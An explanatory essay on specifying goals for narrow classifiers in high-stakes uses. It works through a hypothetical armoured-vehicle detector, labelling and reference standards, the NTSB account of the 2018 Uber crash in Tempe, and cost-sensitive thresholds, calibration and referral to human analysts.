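# Specifying and measuring goals for narrow classification systems in high-stakes settings

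## What does it mean to give a classifier a goal?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might sort emails into "spam" and "not spam", or it might classify chest X-rays, card payments or aerial photographs. Most modern classifiers are built with machine learning. Developers collect examples labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs mostly match those labels. People still have to decide what the right answer is, which mistakes matter, and what will happen after the classifier gives an answer. These decisions make up the system's specification: its purpose, its classes, the rule for labelling examples, how serious each kind of error is, the conditions of use and the performance it must reach.

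Classifiers of this kind are narrow, meaning that each does one fixed task. A spam filter, for example, can only label a message as spam or not spam. Many classifiers also have a goal that looks non-moral, because people can state what counts as success without using a moral word. "Report 'armoured' if the vehicle in the picture carries armour" is a goal of this kind, but "Report the vehicles that it would be right to destroy" is not, because it depends on the moral word "right". The term "non-moral" describes only how people state success. A system with a non-moral goal can still do a lot of harm, and its builders may still need moral judgement to finish the specification.

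Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, listed image classification among the fairly narrow tasks that people delegate to AI, alongside ranking search results and recommending films. They observed that the same kind of delegation had begun in lending, hiring and national defence. In settings like these, a wrong label can do serious harm even when the task is narrow, and the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. Overlooking a tumour, for example, does a different harm from frightening a healthy patient. Many errors are also hard to undo, and labelling later cases correctly does not help the person already harmed.

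### From image to action

A hypothetical system marks vehicles in aerial images as armoured or not armoured. An army headquarters runs it on images of the roads its supply convoys use.

A camera on an aircraft records a road, and other software cuts out a small picture around each vehicle. The classifier receives each picture as a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each point. It is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights, and it turns the grid into one number, the score. Training adjusted the weights until armoured vehicles tended to get high scores and other vehicles low ones. Suppose one vehicle gets a score of 0.83.

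*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials on numerical methods and machine learning, describes how a classifier uses a threshold to turn a score into a decision. The model C gives the input x a score C(x), and x goes into one class if the score is above a threshold T and into the other if it is below. A picture of a vehicle that scores 0.83 is therefore classified as armoured when T is 0.7 but as not armoured when T is 0.9, although the picture and the model are the same. The tutorials add that the score need not be a probability. A score of 0.83 does not necessarily mean that the vehicle is 83 per cent likely to be armoured, and the raw scores of some models can even be negative.

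The people who run the system also have to choose the threshold T, because training the model does not set it. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter". A sensible choice depends on how bad a miss and a false alarm would each be for them.

After the classifier labels the picture of the vehicle, a person or another system acts on the label. An analyst might take a second look at the image, a convoy might take another road, or a weapon might receive a target. The same software could be used in any of these cases, and nothing in the picture would show which one it was.

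### Counting the outcomes

In a hypothetical test, the system classifies 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are armoured. Inspectors then establish what each vehicle was, and testers treat their finding, called the reference label, as correct. Reference labels can be wrong, but we assume for now that these are right. The system reports 95 of the 100 armoured vehicles and misses 5. It also raises 198 false alarms and correctly passes over the other 9,702 unarmoured vehicles.

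| | Vehicle is armoured | Vehicle is not armoured |
|---|---|---|
| System reports "armoured" | 95 true positives | 198 false positives (false alarms) |
| System reports "not armoured" | 5 false negatives (misses) | 9,702 true negatives |

In this vocabulary, "positive" means only that the system reported the class in question, not that the result is good. In the spam filter example in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018), a genuine email in the spam folder is a false positive.

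Engineers summarize these four counts with a few rates. Sensitivity is the share of members of the class that the system finds, here 95 of the 100 armoured vehicles. Its formula is true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. Specificity is the share of non-members that the system correctly leaves out, here 9,702 of the 9,900 unarmoured vehicles. Some texts report the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity, here 198 of the same 9,900.

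The denominators of sensitivity and specificity depend on what the vehicles really are, whereas precision is the share of the system's alarms that are correct, here 95 of 293. An analyst who checks every flagged vehicle will soon notice poor precision, but poor sensitivity is harder to notice because nobody gets a list of the vehicles the system missed.

The base rate is how common the class is among the inputs the system receives, here 100 in 10,000. It depends on the traffic on the road, so if an armoured brigade moves in overnight, the base rate rises even though the model's weights stay the same.

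The table describes the system at only one threshold. If the operators lower the threshold, the system may find some of the 5 vehicles it missed, usually with more false alarms. If they raise it, the system will raise fewer than 198 false alarms but may also miss some of the 95 vehicles it found.

### Three things that people call "the goal"

Three people in the same building could give different but reasonable answers when asked what this system's goal is.

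An officer at headquarters would say the classifier's goal is to keep convoys from running into vehicles that can destroy them. The engineer who drafted the specification would say it is to label any vehicle with armour plate "armoured" and the rest "not armoured", at a required sensitivity and specificity. The colleague who trains the model would point to the loss function, the formula that measures the model's errors during training and that training tries to minimise. That formula uses only the model's scores and the reference labels for a finite set of images, with no term for convoys or armour plate.

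The officer wants to know which vehicles are threats, but the engineer specified a classifier that detects armoured vehicles. A pickup truck carrying an anti-tank missile has no armour but can destroy a convoy, while an armoured ambulance threatens nobody. A system that labels the truck "not armoured" and the ambulance "armoured" meets its specification in both cases but serves the officer badly.

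Another gap opens between the specification and the loss function. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes this gap in ordinary image classification. Designers want a model that classifies any image correctly, but the objective they write down is a proxy that favours the model with the fewest misclassifications in a given training set. In the example of the 10,000 vehicles, the system makes 5 misses and 198 false alarms, or 203 errors in all. A system that always reports "not armoured" makes 100 errors, so by a plain count of errors it is about twice as good, even though it never gives a warning.

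Developers rarely minimise a raw count of errors, because a count gives the training procedure too little indication of which way to shift the weights. A common replacement uses the classifier's score p, which lies between 0 and 1. The loss is −log p for an armoured vehicle and −log(1 − p) for any other vehicle. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.9 for an armoured vehicle adds about 0.11 to the total, and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. A score of 0.9 for an *unarmoured* vehicle also adds about 2.3, so the loss is smoother than a count but still treats both kinds of error equally. If the officer would rather chase forty false alarms than miss one tank, the formula does not reflect that preference. Someone has to add it to the loss or account for it when setting the threshold.

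Rudner and Toner consider good-enough proxies relatively easy to find in some fields, including image classification. That seems fair for sorting holiday photographs, where no class is very rare and no mistake matters much. It seems less so for identifying armoured vehicles on a supply road, where the vehicles are very rare and a mistake can be serious.

Their own example of a proxy that went wrong is a narrow system too. Amazon built a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people whom the company had hired before. The company wanted high ratings for strong candidates. What it had set up was a search for candidates who resembled earlier hires, and the model learned to mark down résumés containing words such as "women's". (How far Amazon used the tool in practice is unclear.)

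Korinek and Balwit instead classify failures by the step at which delegation goes wrong. The person who delegates must work out what they want, then convey it to the system, and the system must then turn it into the right actions. The missile truck is a failure at the first step, since nobody had thought hard enough about what headquarters was worried about. The silent system is a failure at the second. A model with a well-chosen loss function that still mislabels vehicles under snow would be a failure at the third. This scheme helps locate the source of a failure, though Korinek and Balwit admit that the boundaries between the steps are not sharp. They discuss a hypothetical résumé screener, much like Amazon's, that made biased hiring decisions because its training data was biased, and they classify this as a failure of implementation. Rudner and Toner agree about what went wrong in such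 systems but classify the Amazon case as a faulty specification.

### A goal without a plan

All three answers place the goal with people or in something people wrote. Whether the trained classifier has a goal of its own is a separate question, and answering it requires using the word "goal" carefully.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is *optimized* to do, which it calls the system's purpose, from what the system *optimizes* for, which it calls its goal. Under the paper's definition, a system optimizes only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that do well by some standard represented inside it. A bottle cap, the paper's example, keeps water in the bottle but does not search for ways to do so, because a human designer did that searching. An image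 classifier is in roughly the same position. The training procedure searched through possible settings of the weights and kept those with low error, but the resulting network does not, in general, search for anything.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) draws a similar distinction. Pulling a hand off a hot stove is closer to a basic if-then reflex than to carrying out a plan. MuZero, by contrast, learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to plan its moves. The vehicle classifier is more like the reflex. It does not model what headquarters will do with the label "armoured", and it cannot prefer one result over another. It has a goal only in the thin sense that training selected it for a certain result.

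Some researchers also ascribe goals to systems that do not plan. Korinek and Balwit describe a system as pursuing a goal whenever that description is useful, and they give classifying images as an example. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness is not an objective measure, and that to ascribe a goal is to report how well a formal model fits the system. One difficulty is that behaviour often fits several goals at once. A tennis player who wins by a wide margin may have been trying only to win, or trying to win by a wide margin. Similarly, if every armoured vehicle in a test had tracks and no other vehicle did, a classifier's output would fit "report armoured vehicles" and "report vehicles with tracks" equally well.

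For a system this simple, it matters little who is right about the word "goal." Hubinger and colleagues would say the classifier has a purpose, Korinek and Balwit would say it has a goal, and neither would need to assume that it foresees the effects of its labels. The discussion of fit does raise a practical concern, though, because good test results do not establish which of several rules the training procedure has found.

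### Alignment in its simplest form

The word "alignment" came into use among researchers worried about very capable future systems, and many definitions of it mention an AI's goals and values. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have. Research therefore concentrates on behaviour in practice, with a working definition of alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". This definition suits a classifier well because it requires no inner aims, only that the classifier does what its deployers intend.

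Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, call much the same idea Task Reliability. They compare it with two rival concepts, one concerned with damage to society and the other with systems that steer towards undesirable effects in the world. Taken literally, Task Reliability means that a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. If a perfect labeller is possible, all 203 errors in the example count as misalignment, including any false alarm over a muddy lorry. Accounts differ on whether a plain mistake should be called misalignment.

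The plain definition also doesn't address whether the deployers' intentions are good. Korinek and Balwit use the term direct alignment for a system that serves its operator's goals, regardless of its effects on everyone else. A classifier that flawlessly finds armoured vehicles for an army waging an unjust war would be aligned in this sense.

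## How are the classes and the correct answers defined?

The engineer's rule that any vehicle with armour plate is "armoured" works for a tank driving down a road in good light. It works less well for a burned-out tank, an inflatable decoy or an armoured ambulance, and it doesn't cover images too blurred for anyone to identify the vehicle. The engineer has to decide how to classify all of these cases before anyone labels a training image.

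### Writing the specification

The purpose comes first, because it settles cases that the word "armoured" does not. None of the three awkward vehicles could destroy a convoy, so headquarters wants no alarm for any of them. But a crew that clears wrecks from the road needs to know about the burnt-out tank, and an intelligence officer might want to know about the decoy, because someone placed it there deliberately. The engineer could change the class to "able to attack a convoy", which is closer to what headquarters wants and would cover the pickup truck with the missile. But armour is usually easier to see from above than the ability to fight, so the new class would be harder to label and learn.

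Next, the engineer lists the classes. A model with two classes gives one of two answers to every picture, including a picture of a barn roof that the cropping software mistook for a vehicle. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on military uses of the technology, warned that such systems still offer guidance when none of the patterns they have learned applies. The engineer can add "other" for things that analysts recognise but are not on the list, such as the barn, and "unknown" for pictures that analysts cannot make out. Merging these two answers would be a mistake here, because headquarters can ignore a barn but perhaps not an unidentified shape beside a supply road.

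ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers have used since 2012 to compare image classifiers, has 1,000 classes but none for "other". In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 test photographs and found that 3.8 per cent showed nothing from any of the classes. Each of those photographs still had one class as its official correct answer.

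The engineer then writes a labelling rule for borderline objects, and will probably have to rewrite it. Earlier research on ImageNet's faults did not give Volkov and colleagues the reliable guidelines they had expected to start with, and they revised theirs repeatedly as annotators raised questions such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. They kept the label and added a separate mark for toys, drawings and other imitations. The engineer could likewise label decoys "armoured in appearance" and mark them "decoy", so that testers could count the errors on decoys separately. When Volkov and colleagues scored imitations separately, all ten models they tested did worse on them than on single-label photographs in general, by 1.3 to 9.8 percentage points.

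Labellers must also be able to apply the rule. For example, a rule could treat a tank as a wreck if its turret is off or its hull is burnt through, which labellers can judge from a good picture. A rule that treats a tank as a wreck if it can no longer move or fire is harder to apply, because a picture may not show whether it can.

The project team must choose the labellers and decide what to do when they disagree. For example, three analysts may split two to one over how to label a vehicle under a tarpaulin. The team can use the majority's label or ask a senior analyst to decide. It can also record the split, which shows that the picture was hard to label.

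The specification should also state the sensor and the conditions of use. A fresh wreck and a parked tank may look the same in a daylight photograph, while an infrared camera might pick up a warm engine. If nothing in the image distinguishes a good decoy from a real tank, training can't teach a model the difference, and the engineer must either add a sensor or accept the errors. If every training image dates from summer, the engineer should rule out use in snow until someone has tested it.

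Last, the engineer has to decide how long a label stays valid. A tank may stay armoured for decades, but the label "armoured vehicle at this junction" can be false ten minutes later, and a strike based on a record that was correct when an analyst made it can hit the wrong place. An ambulance's legal protection can also change, and this can't be judged from its appearance. A label must also stay attached to the right object. Jatho and Kroll recount how the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* reassigned an Iranian airliner's tracking number to a distant fighter jet in July 1988. When someone asked about the old number, an operator correctly described a descending fighter, and the crew shot down the airliner.

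### Where reference labels come from

In the previous section's test, inspectors had established what each of the 10,000 vehicles was. An army can rarely send inspectors, so in practice its reference labels would come from analysts studying the same kind of images as the model. Medicine has a similar problem, since doctors can often check a reading only by asking other doctors. According to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026), the preferred term in current guidance for medical-imaging AI is "reference standard" rather than "ground truth" where labels can be uncertain. A system's measured performance can change depending on who is on the expert panel and how the panel settles disputes.

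*Ran Score* (2026) describes one procedure in detail. Six chest radiologists independently labelled 450 written X-ray reports, using a list of 21 labels. A label stood if at least four of the six agreed, and no senior reader could overrule them. The project left out cases that the experts found uncertain. This makes the labels cleaner, but the resulting test can't measure how well a system handles those cases. On the supply road, they would include half-hidden vehicles that an enemy has disguised.

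How much experts disagree depends on the task. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) reports that specialists often disagree about ambiguous lung nodules and breast lesions, but less often about broken bones. Its results suggest that hospitals might choose a different model if evaluators accounted for this disagreement instead of forcing one answer per image. In *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026), one reader checked existing chest X-ray labels. Across 707 pairs of an X-ray study and a possible finding, the reader's agreement with the labels was 0.502, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Because there was only one reader, we can't tell how many of the disagreements were the reader's mistakes and how many were errors in the labels.

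Sometimes the labels are accurate but measure something else. Hospitals already hold a written report for each X-ray, so developers can take labels from the text instead of paying doctors to read every image again. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compared labels from the two sources for 12 conditions. Of the 794 positive image labels, 469 (59 per cent) were negative in the report labels. Of the 618 positive report labels, 245 (40 per cent) were negative in the image labels. A classifier that matched the image labels exactly would therefore appear to raise 469 false alarms if testers scored it against the report labels.

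Neither source is simply the truth. A doctor may leave an old, harmless finding out of a report, or include something known from the patient's history that the image barely shows. An army that took its labels from intelligence about which unit was on the road could likewise label a fuel lorry "armoured" because it belonged to a tank battalion.

Showing labellers a suggested class can also influence their answers. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four widely used sets of images, two of them street scenes. At least 11 people judged each object, and they could answer "can't solve". They normally saw a suggested class, but the researchers also collected some answers without one to measure its effect. For kitchen objects in one set, the suggestion raised the probability that labellers chose the suggested class by about 17 percentage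 points. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, the researchers found little or no effect. An analyst who sees "probable tank" next to a blurred picture may be influenced in the same way.

### What wrong labels do to a test

ImageNet gives the best measure of how bad ordinary labels can be. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, gave them related classes in groups so that they did not have to keep 1,000 in mind at once, and had them study each class before labelling. With suggestions from models, the annotators drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight. About 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. For example, a suspension bridge was labelled "pier", and an American sidewinder was labelled as a Saharan viper. A third of the photographs had several valid labels, although the original test accepted only one.

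The new labels raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent on photographs with at least one valid class. The score of EVA-02, an image model trained with ImageNet-style labels, stayed close to 91.3 per cent. About five points of the original gap between them therefore came from the old labels, though part of that change occurred because the new test accepts any valid label for a photograph with several objects.

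The corrected labels are uncertain too. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared them with an earlier relabelling by other people. One relabelling found 11.1 per cent of the original labels wrong, and the other found 15.7 per cent. The two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86 per cent of the photographs. Guo then collected the 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Of the 1,833 for which the newer relabelling gave a clear result, 61 per cent had a wrong label. Only 11 per cent were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are what a researcher looking for hard images would want.

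For a rare class, a much smaller rate of labelling errors is enough to make a test result badly wrong. Suppose the inspectors on the supply road mislabel 1 per cent of each kind of vehicle, which means 1 of the 100 armoured vehicles and 99 of the 9,900 others. Their list of armoured vehicles then has 198 entries, half of them wrong. A perfect classifier reports all 100 armoured vehicles, but only 99 of these are on the list. The testers therefore calculate a sensitivity of 50 per cent (99 out of 198), when the true figure is 100 per cent.

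If a share *e* of the reference labels in a two-class test is wrong, the measured accuracy can be too high or too low by as much as *e*, and a system that scores less than 2*e* above another could be the worse of the two. With 1 per cent of labels wrong, a test cannot establish that a system is 99.5 per cent accurate, however many vehicles the test includes.

Wrong labels can also make a system look better than it is. If the labellers always label tracked excavators as armoured vehicles, a model that has learned the same error will score higher than one that has not. Penquitt and colleagues found something like this in KITTI, where they counted 60 per cent more objects than the original annotators had. One detector trained on KITTI's own labels scored 78.5 out of 100 against the original annotations and 27.3 against the new ones, while a general-purpose detector rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and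 went from fourth place to first. KITTI is the extreme case, since Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings across all four datasets as largely stable. Much of the change in KITTI comes from a difference in specifications rather than carelessness. The original annotators deliberately left out objects in regions they had marked "don't care", whereas the new rule was to label everything visible.

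### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019). She was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report shows in unusual detail how a class list and written rules can make wrong labels fatal.

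The car's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and used the class to predict where the object would go. It normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as standing still. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, though the software might use their measured speed to predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The software also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the object's class changed.

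The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected Herzberg. The later labels came from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
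| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer around, and a one-second hold on braking begins |
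| 0.2 | Bicycle | Hold ends; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. Uber had added the one-second hold because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If, after that second, the hardest braking the design allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software was to warn the operator and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

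The model failed to classify a woman on foot as a pedestrian at any point in 5.6 seconds. In one passage the NTSB attributed this to the missing crosswalk, but its analysis treats the two as separate problems. The system could identify pedestrians but had no provision for them crossing in the middle of a block.

That gap was a fault in the specification, and so was the rule that discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. Any classifier will sometimes change its label for a dark shape at night, and a person pushing a bicycle is a borderline case for almost any list of road users. Had Uber's software kept its record of how she was moving, even wrong labels would have come with several seconds of positions leading across the road. It is harder to say whether that alone would have saved her, because the software would still have predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would follow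 its lane.

Uber had also set conditions of use, which allowed testing on mapped routes at up to 45 miles per hour, ruled out heavy rain and snow, and set no limit on testing at night. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, but had left such crossings out of its software.

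The class list was only part of the cause. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. A television programme had been streaming on her phone throughout the trip. The agency estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor operator oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in braking system, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In a simulation by Volvo, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

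Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. By then its software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block. It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it would brake hard even if that could only make a crash less severe. Volvo's system stayed on, and each car carried two operators. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This was the company's own simulation, and because it combined better recognition with the new rules, it doesn't show which mattered more.

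The NTSB cannot impose rules, so it made recommendations. It asked the federal road-safety agency to require a safety assessment from anyone testing such cars on public roads, and to evaluate each one. It asked Arizona to have experts review applications before granting test permits, and it asked Uber to finish building a formal safety management system.

### Recognising a target and matching a pattern

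A human driver who could not tell whether the shape ahead was a cyclist or a pedestrian would still have seen that somebody was crossing the road. Jatho and Kroll make a similar point about gunners. General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's modernisation command, had described a gunner who must identify 90 per cent of the vehicles on a set of flash cards, and could not imagine a well-trained algorithm failing to do better. Jatho and Kroll replied that the gunner and the algorithm were not doing the same task. The algorithm matches the picture to patterns it already has, while a gunner also works out why something in the scene might be a target, has a rough sense of how sure to be, and can make sense of a situation that no card showed.

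A person looking at the whole scene may notice grass growing through the burnt-out tank's wheels, or soft ground around the decoy with no track marks leading to it. The classifier at headquarters receives a small picture cut out around each vehicle, so it scores the vehicle without most of that evidence.

Jatho and Kroll, writing in 2022, were probably too confident in human judgment. Volkov and colleagues report that, on a set of hard photographs where GPT-4o disagreed with their trained annotators, the annotators accepted the model's answer or worked it into their own about half the time. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might well learn to use track marks in the mud, but it would need the wider image and labels from people who had checked which tanks were real.

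## How are unequal costs of error written into the system?

The choice of threshold depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other, which the class definitions don't specify. Uber made a choice of this kind when it delayed emergency braking to limit the harm from false alarms. The project team can account for this difference after training, by setting the threshold, or during training, by changing the loss function. Experiments from 2025 showed that changing the loss function can produce a worse classifier, even though it looks like the more thorough option.

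### The threshold that costs least

Suppose for now that the score p is an accurate probability, so that one in five vehicles with a score of 0.2 is armoured. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, and let correct answers cost nothing. If the system passes over a vehicle, it makes a miss with probability p, so the expected cost is p × M. If it reports the vehicle, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Reporting is cheaper when

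p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M).

The fraction on the right is the threshold that minimises expected cost. The standard derivation in machine learning is in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Cost-based decision-making developed separately in medicine, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces the medical version to work by Pauker and Kassirer.

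Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold. The officer at headquarters therefore only has to say how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss, without putting a value on a lost convoy. If the answer is forty, the threshold is 1/41, or about 0.024. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is also the default in scikit-learn, a widely used software library. The library's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* says this default is probably not the best choice for a given task.

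When the threshold is low, the label "armoured" doesn't mean that a vehicle is probably armoured. At 0.024, the system applies the label to many vehicles that probably aren't, because missing an armoured vehicle is much worse than giving a false warning. According to Elkan, the essence of cost-sensitive decision-making is that it can be best to act as if one class were true even when another is more probable.

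The same reasoning works with more than two classes. For each answer the system could give, the engineer multiplies the cost of that answer under each true class by the probability of that class, adds up the results, and has the system choose the answer with the lowest total. Supplying the costs is difficult because the team needs one for each possible error, and the number of possible errors rises from two with two classes to twelve with four.

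### One model, two uses

Headquarters uses the system to warn convoys. A false alarm sends a convoy down a longer road, while a miss may destroy it, so the officer decides that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The probability threshold for a warning is therefore 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01.

Another unit wants to use the same model to choose what to fire at. Here a miss lets a tank get away for now, while a false alarm could lead the unit to fire on a bus. The unit decides that a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss, which gives a threshold of 99 / (99 + 1), or 0.99.

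Suppose the score of 0.83 is an accurate probability that the vehicle is armoured. For the convoy, not warning about it has an expected cost of 0.83 × 99, or about 82, while warning has an expected cost of 0.17. For the firing unit, reporting it has an expected cost of 0.17 × 99, or about 17, while not reporting it has an expected cost of 0.83. The system should therefore label the vehicle "armoured" for the convoy and "not armoured" for the firing unit.

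The difference is large over many vehicles. Suppose 100,000 vehicles pass, of which 1,000 are armoured. The model gives 400 of them a score of 0.995, 500 a score of 0.8, 1,500 a score of 0.1 and 2,000 a score of 0.02. The other 95,600 get scores near zero, and 12 of those are armoured. Each score matches the actual proportion of armoured vehicles, so 398 of the first 400 are armoured, 400 of the next 500, and so on. In the table below, the less serious error counts as 1 and the more serious one as 99.

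| Threshold | Armoured vehicles found | Misses | False alarms | Total cost when warning convoys | Total cost when choosing targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 988 | 12 | 3,412 | 4,600 | 337,800 |
| 0.5 | 798 | 202 | 102 | 20,100 | 10,300 |
| 0.99 | 398 | 602 | 2 | 59,600 | 800 |

The default threshold of 0.5 makes the fewest total errors (304) but is a poor choice for both uses. An engineer told only to "find armoured vehicles" could not tell which row to aim for, because the instruction describes both uses equally well. Someone has to supply the ratio of error costs, and it isn't obvious that this should be the engineer.

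### What correct answers cost

The derivation assumed that correct answers cost nothing, but a correct warning also sends the convoy down the longer road. If the detour costs 1 whether or not the alarm is true, a warning about a real tank saves 98 rather than 99. This only moves the threshold from 0.0100 to 0.0101, but the effect is larger when the costs are closer together. If a miss costs 3 and the detour costs 1, the simple formula gives a threshold of 0.25, while counting the detour for correct warnings too gives 0.33.

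Elkan found a mistake of this sort in the cost table for a well-known set of German credit records, which scikit-learn's guide also uses as its example. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But the bank has the same money after a refusal whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both entries for refusal should be equal. The 1 is a lost profit, measured from a different starting point than the 5. The mistake doesn't affect the threshold for refusing a loan here, which is a one-in-six chance of default either way, but it distorts the totals when the bank compares groups of applicants, because the table leaves out the profit from good loans.

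Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's card-payment example, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and one that approves a genuine payment earns 2 per cent of the amount. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a genuine one costs the bank $20 because the customer is annoyed. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40 per cent, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4 per cent. Headquarters might likewise want a lower threshold for a convoy carrying troops than for one carrying empty fuel drums.

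### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 2 in every 100 vehicles with a score of 0.02 turn out to be armoured. The threshold formula depends on calibration. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.005 to a group of vehicles of which 3 in 100 are armoured. With a threshold of 0.01, the system gives no warning for any of them, at an average cost of 2.97 per vehicle, compared with 0.97 if it had given a warning for every one.

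*ERP-RiskBench* (2026), on detecting financial fraud, names the same requirement and a common remedy, Platt scaling. The engineer uses labelled examples that the model did not train on to fit a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Elkan suggests a simpler method for models that rank cases well but produce scores that are too extreme. The engineer tries several thresholds on labelled data and keeps the one that works best.

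Both methods are harder to apply near 0.01 than near 0.5. Among 1,000 vehicles that each have a true probability of 0.01 of being armoured, ten will be armoured on average, but chance will often produce seven or thirteen. Wrong reference labels distort the results more. If inspectors mislabel 1 per cent of vehicles, a group in which 0.5 per cent are armoured will appear to have about 1.5 per cent armoured, which puts it on the wrong side of the threshold.

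A calibrated model can also lose its calibration when the base rate changes. Suppose an armoured brigade arrives and raises the base rate from 1 to 10 per cent. Elkan gives a correction, which is easiest to state in odds, p / (1 − p). The odds for the road as a whole rise elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9, so the odds for each vehicle are also multiplied by 11. A probability of 0.005 becomes about 0.052. If the operators keep using the old scores, the system will pass over a vehicle with this new probability, even though it is five times the threshold. The correction assumes that only the mix of vehicles has changed, so it would not help if the new brigade's tanks were also painted differently.

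### Passing a case to a person

So far the system has had to label every vehicle "armoured" or "not armoured". *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises traditional cost-sensitive methods for forcing a decision in every case, because some cases are too uncertain to decide safely by machine. The system could instead refer those vehicles to an analyst, which takes some time.

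The usual method is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form, in which the system refers a case whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from referring it. For the convoy, we assume a loss of 99 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a referral.

- Passing over the vehicle costs 99p, which is less than 0.5 when p is below about 0.005.
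- Reporting it costs 1 − p, which is less than 0.5 when p is above 0.5.
- Between about 0.005 and 0.5, referral is cheapest.

Of the 100,000 vehicles in the example, the system would refer the 3,500 with scores of 0.02 or 0.1. If the analyst is always right, the total cost falls from 4,600 to 3,040. However, referral would never be the best option if each one cost more than 0.99, because that is the expected cost of either answer in the convoy's hardest case, a vehicle with a score of exactly 0.01.

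For the firing unit, reversing the same costs gives a referral range from 0.5 to about 0.995. The vehicle at 0.83, which the convoy should simply avoid, therefore goes to an analyst before anyone fires at it.

The rule needs accurate probabilities too, but only around the two cut-offs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which both types of error cost 1 and a referral costs 0.2. The system then answers "positive" for any probability above 0.8, so it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. Large errors in the probabilities are still a problem. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performed poorly for this reason and proposed separate referral thresholds for each class.

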